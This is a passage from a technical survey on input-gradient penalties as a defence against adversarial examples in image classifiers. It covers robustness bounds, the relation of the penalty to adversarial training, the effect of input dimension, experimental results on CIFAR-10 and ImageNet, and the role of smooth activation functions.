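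If the gap stays at 0.8 while the gradient norm falls to 0.01 and ω(0.1) rises to 0.9, the linearisation error alone exceeds the gap, even though the gradient is 200 times smaller. The left side is −10, so there is no certificate. An adversarial example may or may not exist within radius 0.1, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

If the loss is smooth and its curvature never exceeds C, then ω(ε) is at most ½Cε². In the sample with the certificate, suppose that C is 60, which gives ω(0.1) = 0.3 as before. Solving 2ε + 30ε² = 0.8 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.133. Other values of the gradient and the curvature show what a penalty could gain:

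| Gradient norm | Curvature limit C | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.219 |

Reducing the gradient from 20 to 2 more than triples the guaranteed radius, but reducing it from 2 to 0 adds less than a quarter. At a local minimum the gradient is zero and the radius is the square root of 2 × gap / C, so only a larger gap or lower curvature can increase it. For the narrow valley with loss 0.1 + 500t², the gap to 0.69 is 0.59 and C is 1,000, so the radius is 0.034, as before.

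The logit margin matters because a network can shrink its gradients without becoming more robust. Dividing all the logits by 100 makes both the margin and its gradient 100 times smaller, but leaves every prediction and adversarial example unchanged. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why one form of defensive distillation fails. That defence raises the softmax temperature, a number by which the network divides its logits, so it shrinks the gradients and the margin together.

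A large gap and a small gradient can also make a sample look more robust than it is when ω is left out. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) estimates an image's distance from an adversarial example by dividing the gap by the gradient norm. It uses this first-order estimate to compare how vulnerable images are. In the one-input model from the previous section, the sample is always at distance 1 from the boundary. With cross-entropy and a threshold of log 2, the estimate is 2.4 when the weight is 2 and 20.5 when the weight is 5. The estimate grows almost ninefold only because the model is more confident. With the logit margin instead, the estimate is exactly 1 for both weights, because the margin is linear in the input and ω is zero.

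### Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee

Two years before the ω bound, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee that uses the steepest slope near the sample instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Let f_c be the score of the class that the network predicts and f_j the score of another class. The lead over class j at the sample is f_c(x) − f_j(x). Choose a ball of radius R around the sample, and let G_j be the largest dual norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j at any point in the ball. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

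min( R, the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j over the other classes j )

The proof follows the straight line from the sample to the altered input. Along this line, the lead over class j shrinks by at most G_j per unit of distance, so eliminating it takes a change at least as large as the lead divided by G_j. This limit on the rate applies only inside the ball, so the guaranteed distance can never exceed R. Since the guarantee holds for every R, one can choose the R that gives the largest distance. Increasing R raises the cap but may bring steeper points into the ball and so increase G_j.

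The invented two-class sample has a lead of 0.8, a gradient norm of 2 and a curvature of at most 60, so the slope within radius R is at most 2 + 60R. With R = 0.05, the slope limit is 5 and the lead divided by it is 0.16, but the guarantee is only 0.05 because the limit holds only within R. With R = 0.2, the limit is 14 and the guarantee is 0.057. The best choice is R = 0.1, where the limit is 8 and the guarantee is 0.1.

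The ω bound for the same sample was larger, at 0.133, because Hein and Andriushchenko apply the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, even though the actual slope starts at 2 and can increase only gradually. If the loss had a slope of 120 somewhere far from the sample, the global Lipschitz bound would be 0.007.

Hein and Andriushchenko prefer a local bound because an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and its global Lipschitz constant would reflect only those transitions. Their bound is exact for linear classifiers. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU, they also derive an upper bound on the maximum slope in the ball. In their experiments, this local upper bound was up to eight times smaller than a global one. The method could in principle handle more layers, but it would have to consider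 almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

They also propose a penalty, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, on the gradient differences between classes. The ordinary loss gradient is closely related to it. Since the probabilities add up to one, the identity from the previous section becomes

∇ₓL = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇fⱼ − ∇f_c)

when c is the correct class. The loss gradient is thus a sum of the same differences, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Both penalties act on gradients at the training samples, while the guarantee depends on gradients throughout a ball.

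### Why an estimated bound is not a certificate

For deep networks, the steepest slope in a ball and the exact value of ω(ε) are hard to compute, so a common substitute is to sample. CLEVER, the robustness score in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses batches of random points near the image. It computes the gradient norm of f_c − f_j at each point, keeps the largest value from each batch, and fits these values with a reverse Weibull distribution, which models maxima that have an upper limit. The fitted upper limit serves as the estimate of the steepest slope, and the score is the lead divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

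The arithmetic is the same as in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, but the estimated slope may be too low, which would make the network look safer than it is. If the lead is 0.8 and the estimated slope is 4, the calculated radius is 0.2. If a narrow region that the sample missed has a slope of 10, using that slope gives a radius of only 0.08. Random points easily miss such regions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and an attacker will look for them. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

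Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, prove a guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers. But to compute the score, they again use extreme value theory to estimate a quantity in the formula, so the score is not a certificate.

Finlay and Oberman estimate L and ω(ε) in much the same way, and they call the resulting bounds heuristic. For a CIFAR-10 network with a squared ℓ1 penalty and λ = 0.1, their ω bound put the error under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2/255 at no more than 19.40%, but actual attacks on 1,000 images produced an error of 24.92%. A valid upper bound could not be lower than the true error on the same images. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating ω(ε). The bound still seems useful for comparing networks, but it does not prove that a network is robust.

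### The penalty as approximate adversarial training

The same inequality also shows what the gradient penalty leaves out as an approximation to adversarial training. It applies to any loss, including cross-entropy. Write g for the dual norm of the input gradient. If the attacker may use any change up to size δ, the largest loss is at most

L(x) + δg + ω(δ)

Dropping ω(δ) leaves the plain penalty from the previous section, with weight δ. Finlay and Oberman's text has 1/δ instead, which would make the penalty grow as the attacker became weaker. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, independently derive the penalty with the radius δ as its weight.

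Some forms of adversarial training average the loss on the original sample with the loss on the attacked one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the coefficient of the gradient penalty is then half the attack radius.

For the squared penalty, the attacker again pays r²/(2δ) for a change of size r. The previous section treated the loss as linear. If its curvature is instead at most C, the attacker's net gain is at most

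rg + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ) = rg − ½(1/δ − C)r²

As long as δ is less than 1/C, this is a parabola that opens downwards. Its highest point is at r = δg/(1 − δC), where its value is

½ × δ/(1 − δC) × g²

The worst loss minus the attack cost is therefore at most the original loss plus (λ/2)g², with λ = δ/(1 − δC). Finlay and Oberman give the same λ but print ω(ε) = ε²C without the factor of one half, which would make the denominator 1 − 2δC.

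One can choose λ without knowing δ or the curvature limit C, because λ absorbs both. But the attacker that a given λ corresponds to depends on C, since δ = λ/(1 + λC). With λ = 0.1 and C = 60, δ is about 0.014. If C rises to 1,000, δ falls to about 0.001, which corresponds to an attacker whose changes are penalised about 14 times as heavily. The curvature depends on the weights, so a fixed λ does not correspond to a fixed attacker during training. Minimising the penalised loss is therefore a good substitute for adversarial training only if the curvature does not grow too large.

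To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or PGD adversarial training, varying the strength of each. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method was used, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was nearly the same for all three methods. However, the attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the first-order approximation is most accurate for such small changes.

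Another of their measurements suggests that the first-order prediction still has a considerable error. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, they divided the actual rise in loss under attack by ε and compared the result with the gradient norm at the image. Gradients near the image were about twice as large as at the image itself, so the loss rose by roughly twice as much as predicted, even though the attacks could change pixel values by only 0.08% of the range. Gradient norms can therefore rank networks well by vulnerability and still underestimate how much damage an attack does.

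### An exact link through the class scores

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an equivalence for the logit Jacobian J instead of the loss gradient. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest change in the logits, in ℓq norm, that an input change of ℓp norm 1 can cause in the linearised network. When p and q are both 2, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of J.

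A ReLU network is exactly linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. If an attack stays inside this region, an input change v shifts the logits by exactly Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. The largest shift an attack of radius ε can produce is therefore ε times the operator norm of J. Adversarial training that penalises this shift penalises the operator norm at the sample. Each attack step multiplies by J in the forward pass and by its transpose in the backward pass, much like the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the largest singular value.

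This equivalence depends on the attack's loss being the ℓq distance between the original and altered logits. Ordinary PGD training uses cross-entropy, and its attacks can cross many regions. The result is therefore more useful as a description of what adversarial training does near a sample than as a guarantee of robustness within a given radius.

In the identity ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), the vector p − y has an ℓ2 length of at most √2, so a small spectral norm of J always implies a small input gradient. The converse fails because p − y shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct label, so the gradient can be small even when the spectral norm of J is large.

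Computing the norm can again lead to underestimation. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) tested the adaptive power method, which Roth and colleagues use, on a two-by-two matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correct norm is 2, the largest change in any single output for an input change of ℓ2 length 1. The method starts in a random direction and then follows whichever output changes most. With a probability of at least 0.295, it follows the wrong output and returns 1. If this can happen with two inputs, a search through a large network may well miss the worst direction too.

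### The number of inputs

Whether a gradient counts as small also depends on how many inputs the attacker can change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose that every partial derivative of the loss has a size of 0.001 and that ε is 4/255. Changing a single value by ε moves the loss by only about 0.000016. When all the values change in the direction that raises the loss, the predicted rise is

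150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

With random signs, the typical change is only about 0.006, because √150,528 ≈ 388 replaces 150,528 in the same product. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 151, even though its ℓ2 norm is only 0.39.

The predicted worst-case rise in the loss under an ℓ∞ attack stays constant as images get larger only if each partial derivative shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many newly initialised networks it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, so the predicted rise grows with √d. This happens because programs draw the initial weights into a unit with n inputs at random with a variance of 2/n, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer.

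The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The expected square of this product has a factor of 2/n for each layer and a factor of one half for each ReLU, since each ReLU is off half of the time. Wider hidden layers add paths but reduce the contribution of each path by the same proportion. Everything cancels except the number of inputs to the first layer, d, so the expected square of the derivative is 1/d regardless of depth or hidden-layer width.

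The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, that layers are independent, that half of the ReLUs are off regardless of the weights, and that all inputs connect to the output in similar ways. Standard initialisation roughly satisfies these assumptions, but training breaks them. The theorem does not cover residual networks, and average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean, weakens the effect. For ℓ2 attacks, the predicted rise with √d occurs only if the radius also grows with √d, as it does when the typical change per pixel stays the same. With a fixed ℓ2 radius, the theory predicts no rise.

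To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The average ℓ1 gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability increased with it, while accuracy on clean images did not change with image size. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

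Copying pixels adds no information, so the images can't explain this growth. A network could average each block of copies and then respond exactly as it would to the small image, so it would be no more vulnerable. This fits Tanay and Griffin's objection that high dimension does not by itself cause adversarial examples. The experiment suggests, however, that ordinary training doesn't find such a network.

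The same experiments showed a problem with penalising gradients only at the training samples. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the difference grew with √d. Even with PGD training, the norms remained much higher on the test images. A guarantee for a new image depends on the gradient at that image, so a low penalty at the end of training can make the network seem more robust than it is.

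## How robust are classifiers trained with the penalty?

Classifiers trained with a gradient penalty withstand attacks far better than ordinary classifiers do, but usually not as well as adversarially trained ones. The gap depends on the attack, the perturbation radius and the network's activation function. The experiments run from 2017 to 2026, and those from before 2025 are now out of date. The earliest are also the least reliable, because they used weaker attacks than AutoAttack, which did not appear until 2020.

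### Digits and letters, 2017

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the squared ℓ2 penalty with adversarial training (FGSM at ε = 0.3) and with no defence. They attacked every network with FGSM examples made for that network (a white-box attack) and with examples made for the other networks (a transferred attack).

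On transferred examples, the penalised networks did best when ε was large, but adversarial training was sometimes slightly ahead at ε = 0.3 and below. Under white-box attack, the penalised networks "seem vulnerable", as Ross and Doshi-Velez put it. They conclude that the penalty improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but their results support this only for transferred examples. A defence has to hold against an attacker who knows the network, and a single FGSM step is a weak test of whether it does.

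Adversarial examples made for the penalised networks also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, a network trained with both defences did best against white-box attacks and most transferred attacks, but no network stayed robust to examples made for a penalised network. An attacker without access to the target could therefore train a penalised network and use its adversarial examples against the target.

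Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a study with 11 people. They altered digits with targeted attacks, which keep changing an image until the network gives an answer the attacker chose, and asked the participants what each image showed. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's answer as the most plausible for 16.4% of the images made for a penalised network and 2.0% for an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Some of these attacks succeeded because they had turned one digit into another, which is hardly a fault in the classifier. The study is too small to show much more, and the differences in how reasonable people found the networks' mistakes were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

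### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2019

Finlay and Oberman tested the finite-difference version of the penalty on larger networks and with stronger attacks. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset with four methods and kept the smallest successful change for each image. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNeXt-34, a variant of the ResNet, with the squared ℓ1 penalty. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with seven-step adversarial training at a radius of either 2/255 or 8/255. The error rates under ℓ∞ attacks were:

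| Training | Clean images | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% |
| penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

The penalty with λ = 1 cut the error at 8/255 from nearly 99% to 58.69%, in less than half the time adversarial training took. Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training is more robust "by about 5%". That figure is the 4.79-point gap at 8/255 between the penalized network and the one adversarially trained at 2/255. The natural comparison is with the network adversarially trained at 8/255, whose error at that radius is 12.67 points lower than the penalized network's.

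In these results, the penalty is faster than adversarial training but does not offer a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training at 2/255 made fewer errors than the stronger penalty on clean images and under both attacks, although the difference at 2/255 is small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. The penalty arguably strikes a better balance than adversarial training at 8/255, which produced a robust network with a clean error of 16.33%.

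The network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1 appeared more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the network adversarially trained at 8/255. The attacks needed an average distance of 0.81 to fool it, compared with 0.74 for the adversarially trained network. However, the adversarially trained network had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, while the penalty matched the ℓ2 attacks in the test. The penalised network also misclassified about a fifth of clean images. With λ = 0.1, the average distance was 0.63, slightly below the 0.66 of the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which also made fewer errors on clean images.

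On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the squared ℓ2 penalty and measured top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the correct label is not among the network's top five. With λ = 1, clean error rose from 6.94% to 10.26%. Error under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2/255 fell from 90.21% to 52.79%, but at 8/255 it was still 95.93%, so even by this lenient measure the network had almost no robustness at the larger radius. An ℓ1 penalty might have done better against ℓ∞ attacks. Finlay and Oberman did not have time to train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet, so the experiment shows that the penalty helps at that scale but not how it compares with adversarial training.

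Small gradients can cause an attack that follows gradients to miss adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Two of the four attacks were included to check for this. The Boundary attack uses no gradients, and the LogBarrier attack does not depend on the slope at the original image. The other two were PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks did so for a significant portion. Testing with PGD alone would have made the networks look more robust than they were.

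Randomised smoothing provides another check, one that does not depend on any attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For this smoothed classifier, one can calculate a radius within which, with high probability, no change to the image alters the answer. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a certified error of 92% after smoothing, meaning that the method could certify only 8% of the images. The network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1 had a certified error of 63%, and two methods designed for smoothing had 57% and 43%. The certificates cover only the smoothed classifier, but they are good evidence that the penalty does more than hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks.

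### ImageNet with a transformer, 2024

The best results for the penalty come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who tested it on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Their main network was Swin-B, the base-sized version of the Swin Transformer. They trained one copy with the ℓ1 penalty on unaltered images and another with three-step adversarial training at radius 4/255, following what was then the best available recipe. Accuracy was:

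| Training | Clean images | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The ordinary network failed on every image at the smallest radius. The penalised network never trained on an attacked image, yet it reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 4/255 and was slightly more accurate on clean images. This is much better than the 2019 result, although the radius is half as large.

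The gap to adversarial training grows from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the first two gaps might be larger if the adversarial training had used a smaller radius. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results suggest the same. Against attacks of 2/255, their network trained at that radius had an error of 16.80%, and the one trained at 8/255 had 22.86%. But the penalty's weight was also set for attacks of 4/255, so a fair comparison at a smaller radius would adjust both methods.

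Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues extended the comparison to a radius of 32/255, using 100-step PGD attacks. The gap kept growing at first but always stayed below 10 points. This limit is less impressive at large radii, where the accuracy of both networks falls towards zero and leaves no room for a wide gap.

The bounds in the previous section would predict a gap that widens with the radius, since the linearisation error matters more the further an attack can move. On clean images, the two robust networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. But along the path of an attack, the penalised network's gradient grew faster than the other robust network's.

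Several checks suggest that AutoAttack did not badly overestimate the network's robustness. Doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and a larger version of AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08. The penalised network correctly classified 63.59% of the images when attacked with examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, and about 54% when attacked directly with PGD. If the penalty had mainly hidden useful gradients, the transferred examples would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did.

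The experiments also included single-step adversarial training with FGSM, which is equivalent to the ℓ1 penalty to first order. For the first 43 epochs, the FGSM-trained network was nearly as robust as the penalised one, trailing by only 0.8 points just before the end of that period. Its robustness then collapsed, and at epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse, so the penalty seems to be the safer of the two approximations, at least with this architecture.

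Penalising the gradient at altered images improved robust accuracy only slightly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images and trained for ten more epochs, robust accuracy rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. They also gave the adversarially trained network one more epoch of training with the penalty at attacked images, which raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%.

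A repeat of the main comparison on CIFAR-10 used a small ResNet and a radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the penalised network scored 39.60% and the adversarially trained one 42.05%. On clean images, the penalised network scored higher, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

The small gap on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weak baseline. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network classified about 84% of clean images and 54% of attacked ones correctly at the same radius, though it had a different architecture and faced different attacks. The ImageNet comparison is more convincing because its baseline was close to the best result at the time for a network of that size.

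### Why smooth activation functions matter

Earlier researchers had tried nearly the same penalty and found that it gave much less robustness than adversarial training, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether the activation function explained the gap. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the modified networks for three epochs and gave the ReLU network the same extra training. They then trained one copy of each network with the penalty and another with adversarial training, for 50 epochs. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

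| Activation function | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points when training with the penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. With a smooth activation function, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training.

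The reason is how gradient descent lowers the penalty. Take a single unit with output φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function, and suppose that w = 2 and wx + b = 0.1. The slope of the output with respect to x is w times the slope of φ. With ReLU, the slope of φ is 1 here, so the output's slope is 2 and the penalty, which is the square of that slope, is 4. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and remove the penalty. But a tiny change in b leaves the slope at 2, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero, and gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. It can reduce the slope only by shrinking w, which also weakens the unit's response to useful features.

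With GeLU, the slope of the same unit is about 1.16 and the squared penalty is about 1.34. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is about 3.7, so gradient descent lowers b and the slope falls gradually. In a full ReLU network, b still affects the penalty, but only through the predicted probabilities. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives with respect to the weights, which may be why the activation function made so little difference to it.

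The ReLU network's 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack is due more to failed training than to a lack of robustness. Its clean accuracy had collapsed, so it had few correct answers even before the attack. It kept about 40% of them under attack, compared with 50% for the GeLU network. A weaker penalty might have left the ReLU network both more accurate and more robust. Smooth activation functions seem to be necessary for a penalty this strong, computed exactly, on ImageNet, but they are not always necessary, since Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained a good deal of robustness on CIFAR-10.

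### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

A heavier penalty makes a network more robust up to a point but lowers its clean accuracy. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results with the squared ℓ1 penalty, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 raised clean error by 2.57 points and lowered adversarial error at 8/255 by 11.72 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on Swin-B while keeping the sum of the two weights in the objective at 2. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest of any setting they tried, but lowered clean accuracy from 77.78% to about 76.2%.

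A heavier penalty does not close the gap with adversarial training. The adversarially trained Swin-B reached 56.12% robust accuracy and 77.20% clean accuracy. At a penalty weight of 1.2, the penalised network was still about half a point more accurate on clean images, but at 1.4 it was behind on both measures.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks ImageNet networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius of 4/255. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took their strongest comparison from it, an adversarially trained Swin-L with 59.56% robust and 78.53% clean accuracy. The best penalised network was about 7 points behind in robust accuracy. Roughly half of that difference comes from size, since the leaderboard's adversarially trained Swin-B, a smaller network than Swin-L, had 56.16%. The comparison did not include a penalised Swin-L, so it is unclear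 whether penalised networks would gain as much from the larger size.

### What the gradients of robust networks look like

Robust networks have much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones, whichever method produced them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
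|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 |

Finlay and Oberman found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm and a loss based on the margin. The average gradient norm was 3.05 for the ordinary network, 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255, and 0.35 with the squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1. The penalty was especially good at reducing extreme values. It cut the largest gradient norm from 122.34 to 1.33, compared with 2.52 after adversarial training.

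Gradient norms clearly separate robust networks from ordinary ones but are less useful for comparing robust networks with each other. The penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm but differed by 4.5 points under AutoAttack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a much closer match between gradient norms and vulnerability, but they used smaller attacks. The two Swin-B networks also barely differ at a small attack radius of 1/255.

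Within a single network, gradients are also smaller on average for images where an attack fails. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average ℓ1 norm was 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on those where it succeeded. Part of this difference comes from images that the network misclassified before any attack, so it is weaker evidence that a small gradient protects an image than it first appears. These images are 23% of the total, and the two averages combine to the overall average of 37 only if the second group includes them, which means they make up more than half of that group. Because ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), a confident wrong answer tends to produce a large loss gradient even when the logits are no more sensitive to the input than elsewhere.

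The distributions of gradient norms support this. For the adversarially trained network, the norms on clean images had two peaks, and the upper peak consisted mostly of misclassified images. The penalised network had a single peak and many more small gradients on images it misclassified, which shows that a flat loss does not mean the answer is correct.

An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise when plotted as an image, while a robust network's gradient resembles the original photograph, with large values along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel and the logarithm of the edge strength there. It was about −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust versions. The ordinary network was therefore most sensitive in flat areas such as sky or walls, where a change in brightness carries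 little information about the object.

To test whether this pattern helps cause robustness, they trained a network to have edge-like gradients without penalising their norm. For each image, the training program picks a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigns higher probability, and computes the gradient of that class's logit. It then adds a penalty that depends on the angle between this gradient and a map of the image's edges. Shrinking the gradient does not change the angle, so the penalty acts only on the gradient's direction.

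The resulting Swin-B classified 76.80% of clean images correctly and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was about 62% of what adversarial training achieved, while the ordinary network scored 0.00%. The result suggests that other properties of the gradient are worth controlling besides its norm, although training may have reduced the norm as a side effect.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but their own failed attempts make that doubtful. When they aligned the edges with the absolute values of the class gradient instead, the gradient took on the shape of the image, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. Edge-like gradients are therefore not enough for robustness. Smoothness between neighboring pixels seems to matter too, and the version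 that worked produced both. Another attempt, which aligned the edges with the loss gradient, had made no progress after 27 epochs.

Copying other features of robust gradients can also fail to improve robustness. The adversarially trained Swin-B had many very small gradient entries in the green colour channel, but doubling the penalty's weight on that channel lowered clean accuracy from 77.74% to 77.38% and robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

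### Work from 2025 and 2026

Tsyganov and colleagues compared penalties on four norms of the logit Jacobian by training a WideResNet-16-10 on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet. They tested the Frobenius, spectral and infinity norms, along with the two-to-infinity norm, which they proposed. The two-to-infinity norm is the largest ℓ2 length of any row of a matrix. Their Jacobian has one row per pixel, so this norm measures how strongly the logits respond to the most influential pixel.

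The new penalty did best under a two-step PGD attack at 2/255, raising accuracy from 11.7% without a penalty to 14.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on TinyImageNet. The Frobenius penalty reached 13.3% and 20.7%. On CIFAR-100 it slightly lowered accuracy under FGSM, from 24.4% to 23.5%. On TinyImageNet the spectral and infinity penalties did about the same as no penalty or slightly worse, at 20.0% and 19.7%.

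These gains are small, and two-step PGD is a weak attack, so some or all of the improvement might disappear under AutoAttack. The Frobenius, spectral and infinity penalties barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 75.7% to 75.8% with them and 75.5% without a penalty. In the experiments with large gains in robustness, clean accuracy fell by several points, so the Jacobian penalties here were probably too weak to show how much robustness they can provide. The comparison is better evidence about which norm helps ordinary training than about which norm best protects against attacks.

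Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do not use the input gradient. At each layer, their method takes the difference σ(z) − z between the output and input of the ReLUs and passes it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed, which gives a shift in the logits. It then adds a scaled copy of this shift to the network's actual logits and penalises the network if the new logits no longer support its prediction. Computing the penalty requires only forward passes, followed by the usual backward pass to update the weights.

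Propagating the same differences σ(z) − z backwards through the weights gives one direction in input space for each ReLU layer. Johnson and Rim tested whether adversarial perturbations lie along these directions. AutoAttack made an MNIST network misclassify 28.01% of the images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. A few directions thus account for much of the attack's success on this network, though the regulariser penalises only the corresponding shifts in the logits.

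Training with the regulariser takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Johnson and Rim measure an attack's radius as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. Their networks are as robust as those from three-step adversarial training up to a radius of 0.02, and as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training up to 0.012. Beyond these radii, the adversarially trained networks are more robust.

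Those radii are very small. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a relative radius of 0.02 allows a change of length 0.18, whereas an FGSM attack at ε = 0.25 can change the image by a length of 7. The undefended MNIST network still had 88.40% accuracy at a relative radius of 0.075, down from 99.48% on clean images. At 0.02, a defence has even less accuracy to recover, so matching adversarial training there is not a demanding test. Johnson and Rim justify small radii by arguing that adversarial changes were originally supposed to be imperceptible, and they make no claim beyond MNIST. They still describe multi-step adversarial training as the standard for judging new defences, and the computation it requires as the main reason to look for alternatives.

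## How can a sample lie on a flat spot and still be easy to misclassify?

The loss can be flat at a sample and rise steeply a short distance away. This is not unusual, because ordinary training tends to flatten the loss at the training samples even without a gradient penalty, whether or not the flat area is wide enough to stop an attacker.

### A close fit already flattens the loss

Cross-entropy cannot go below zero. If a differentiable loss with this property equals zero at some input, that input is a minimum and the gradient there is zero, however close to that input the loss starts to rise.

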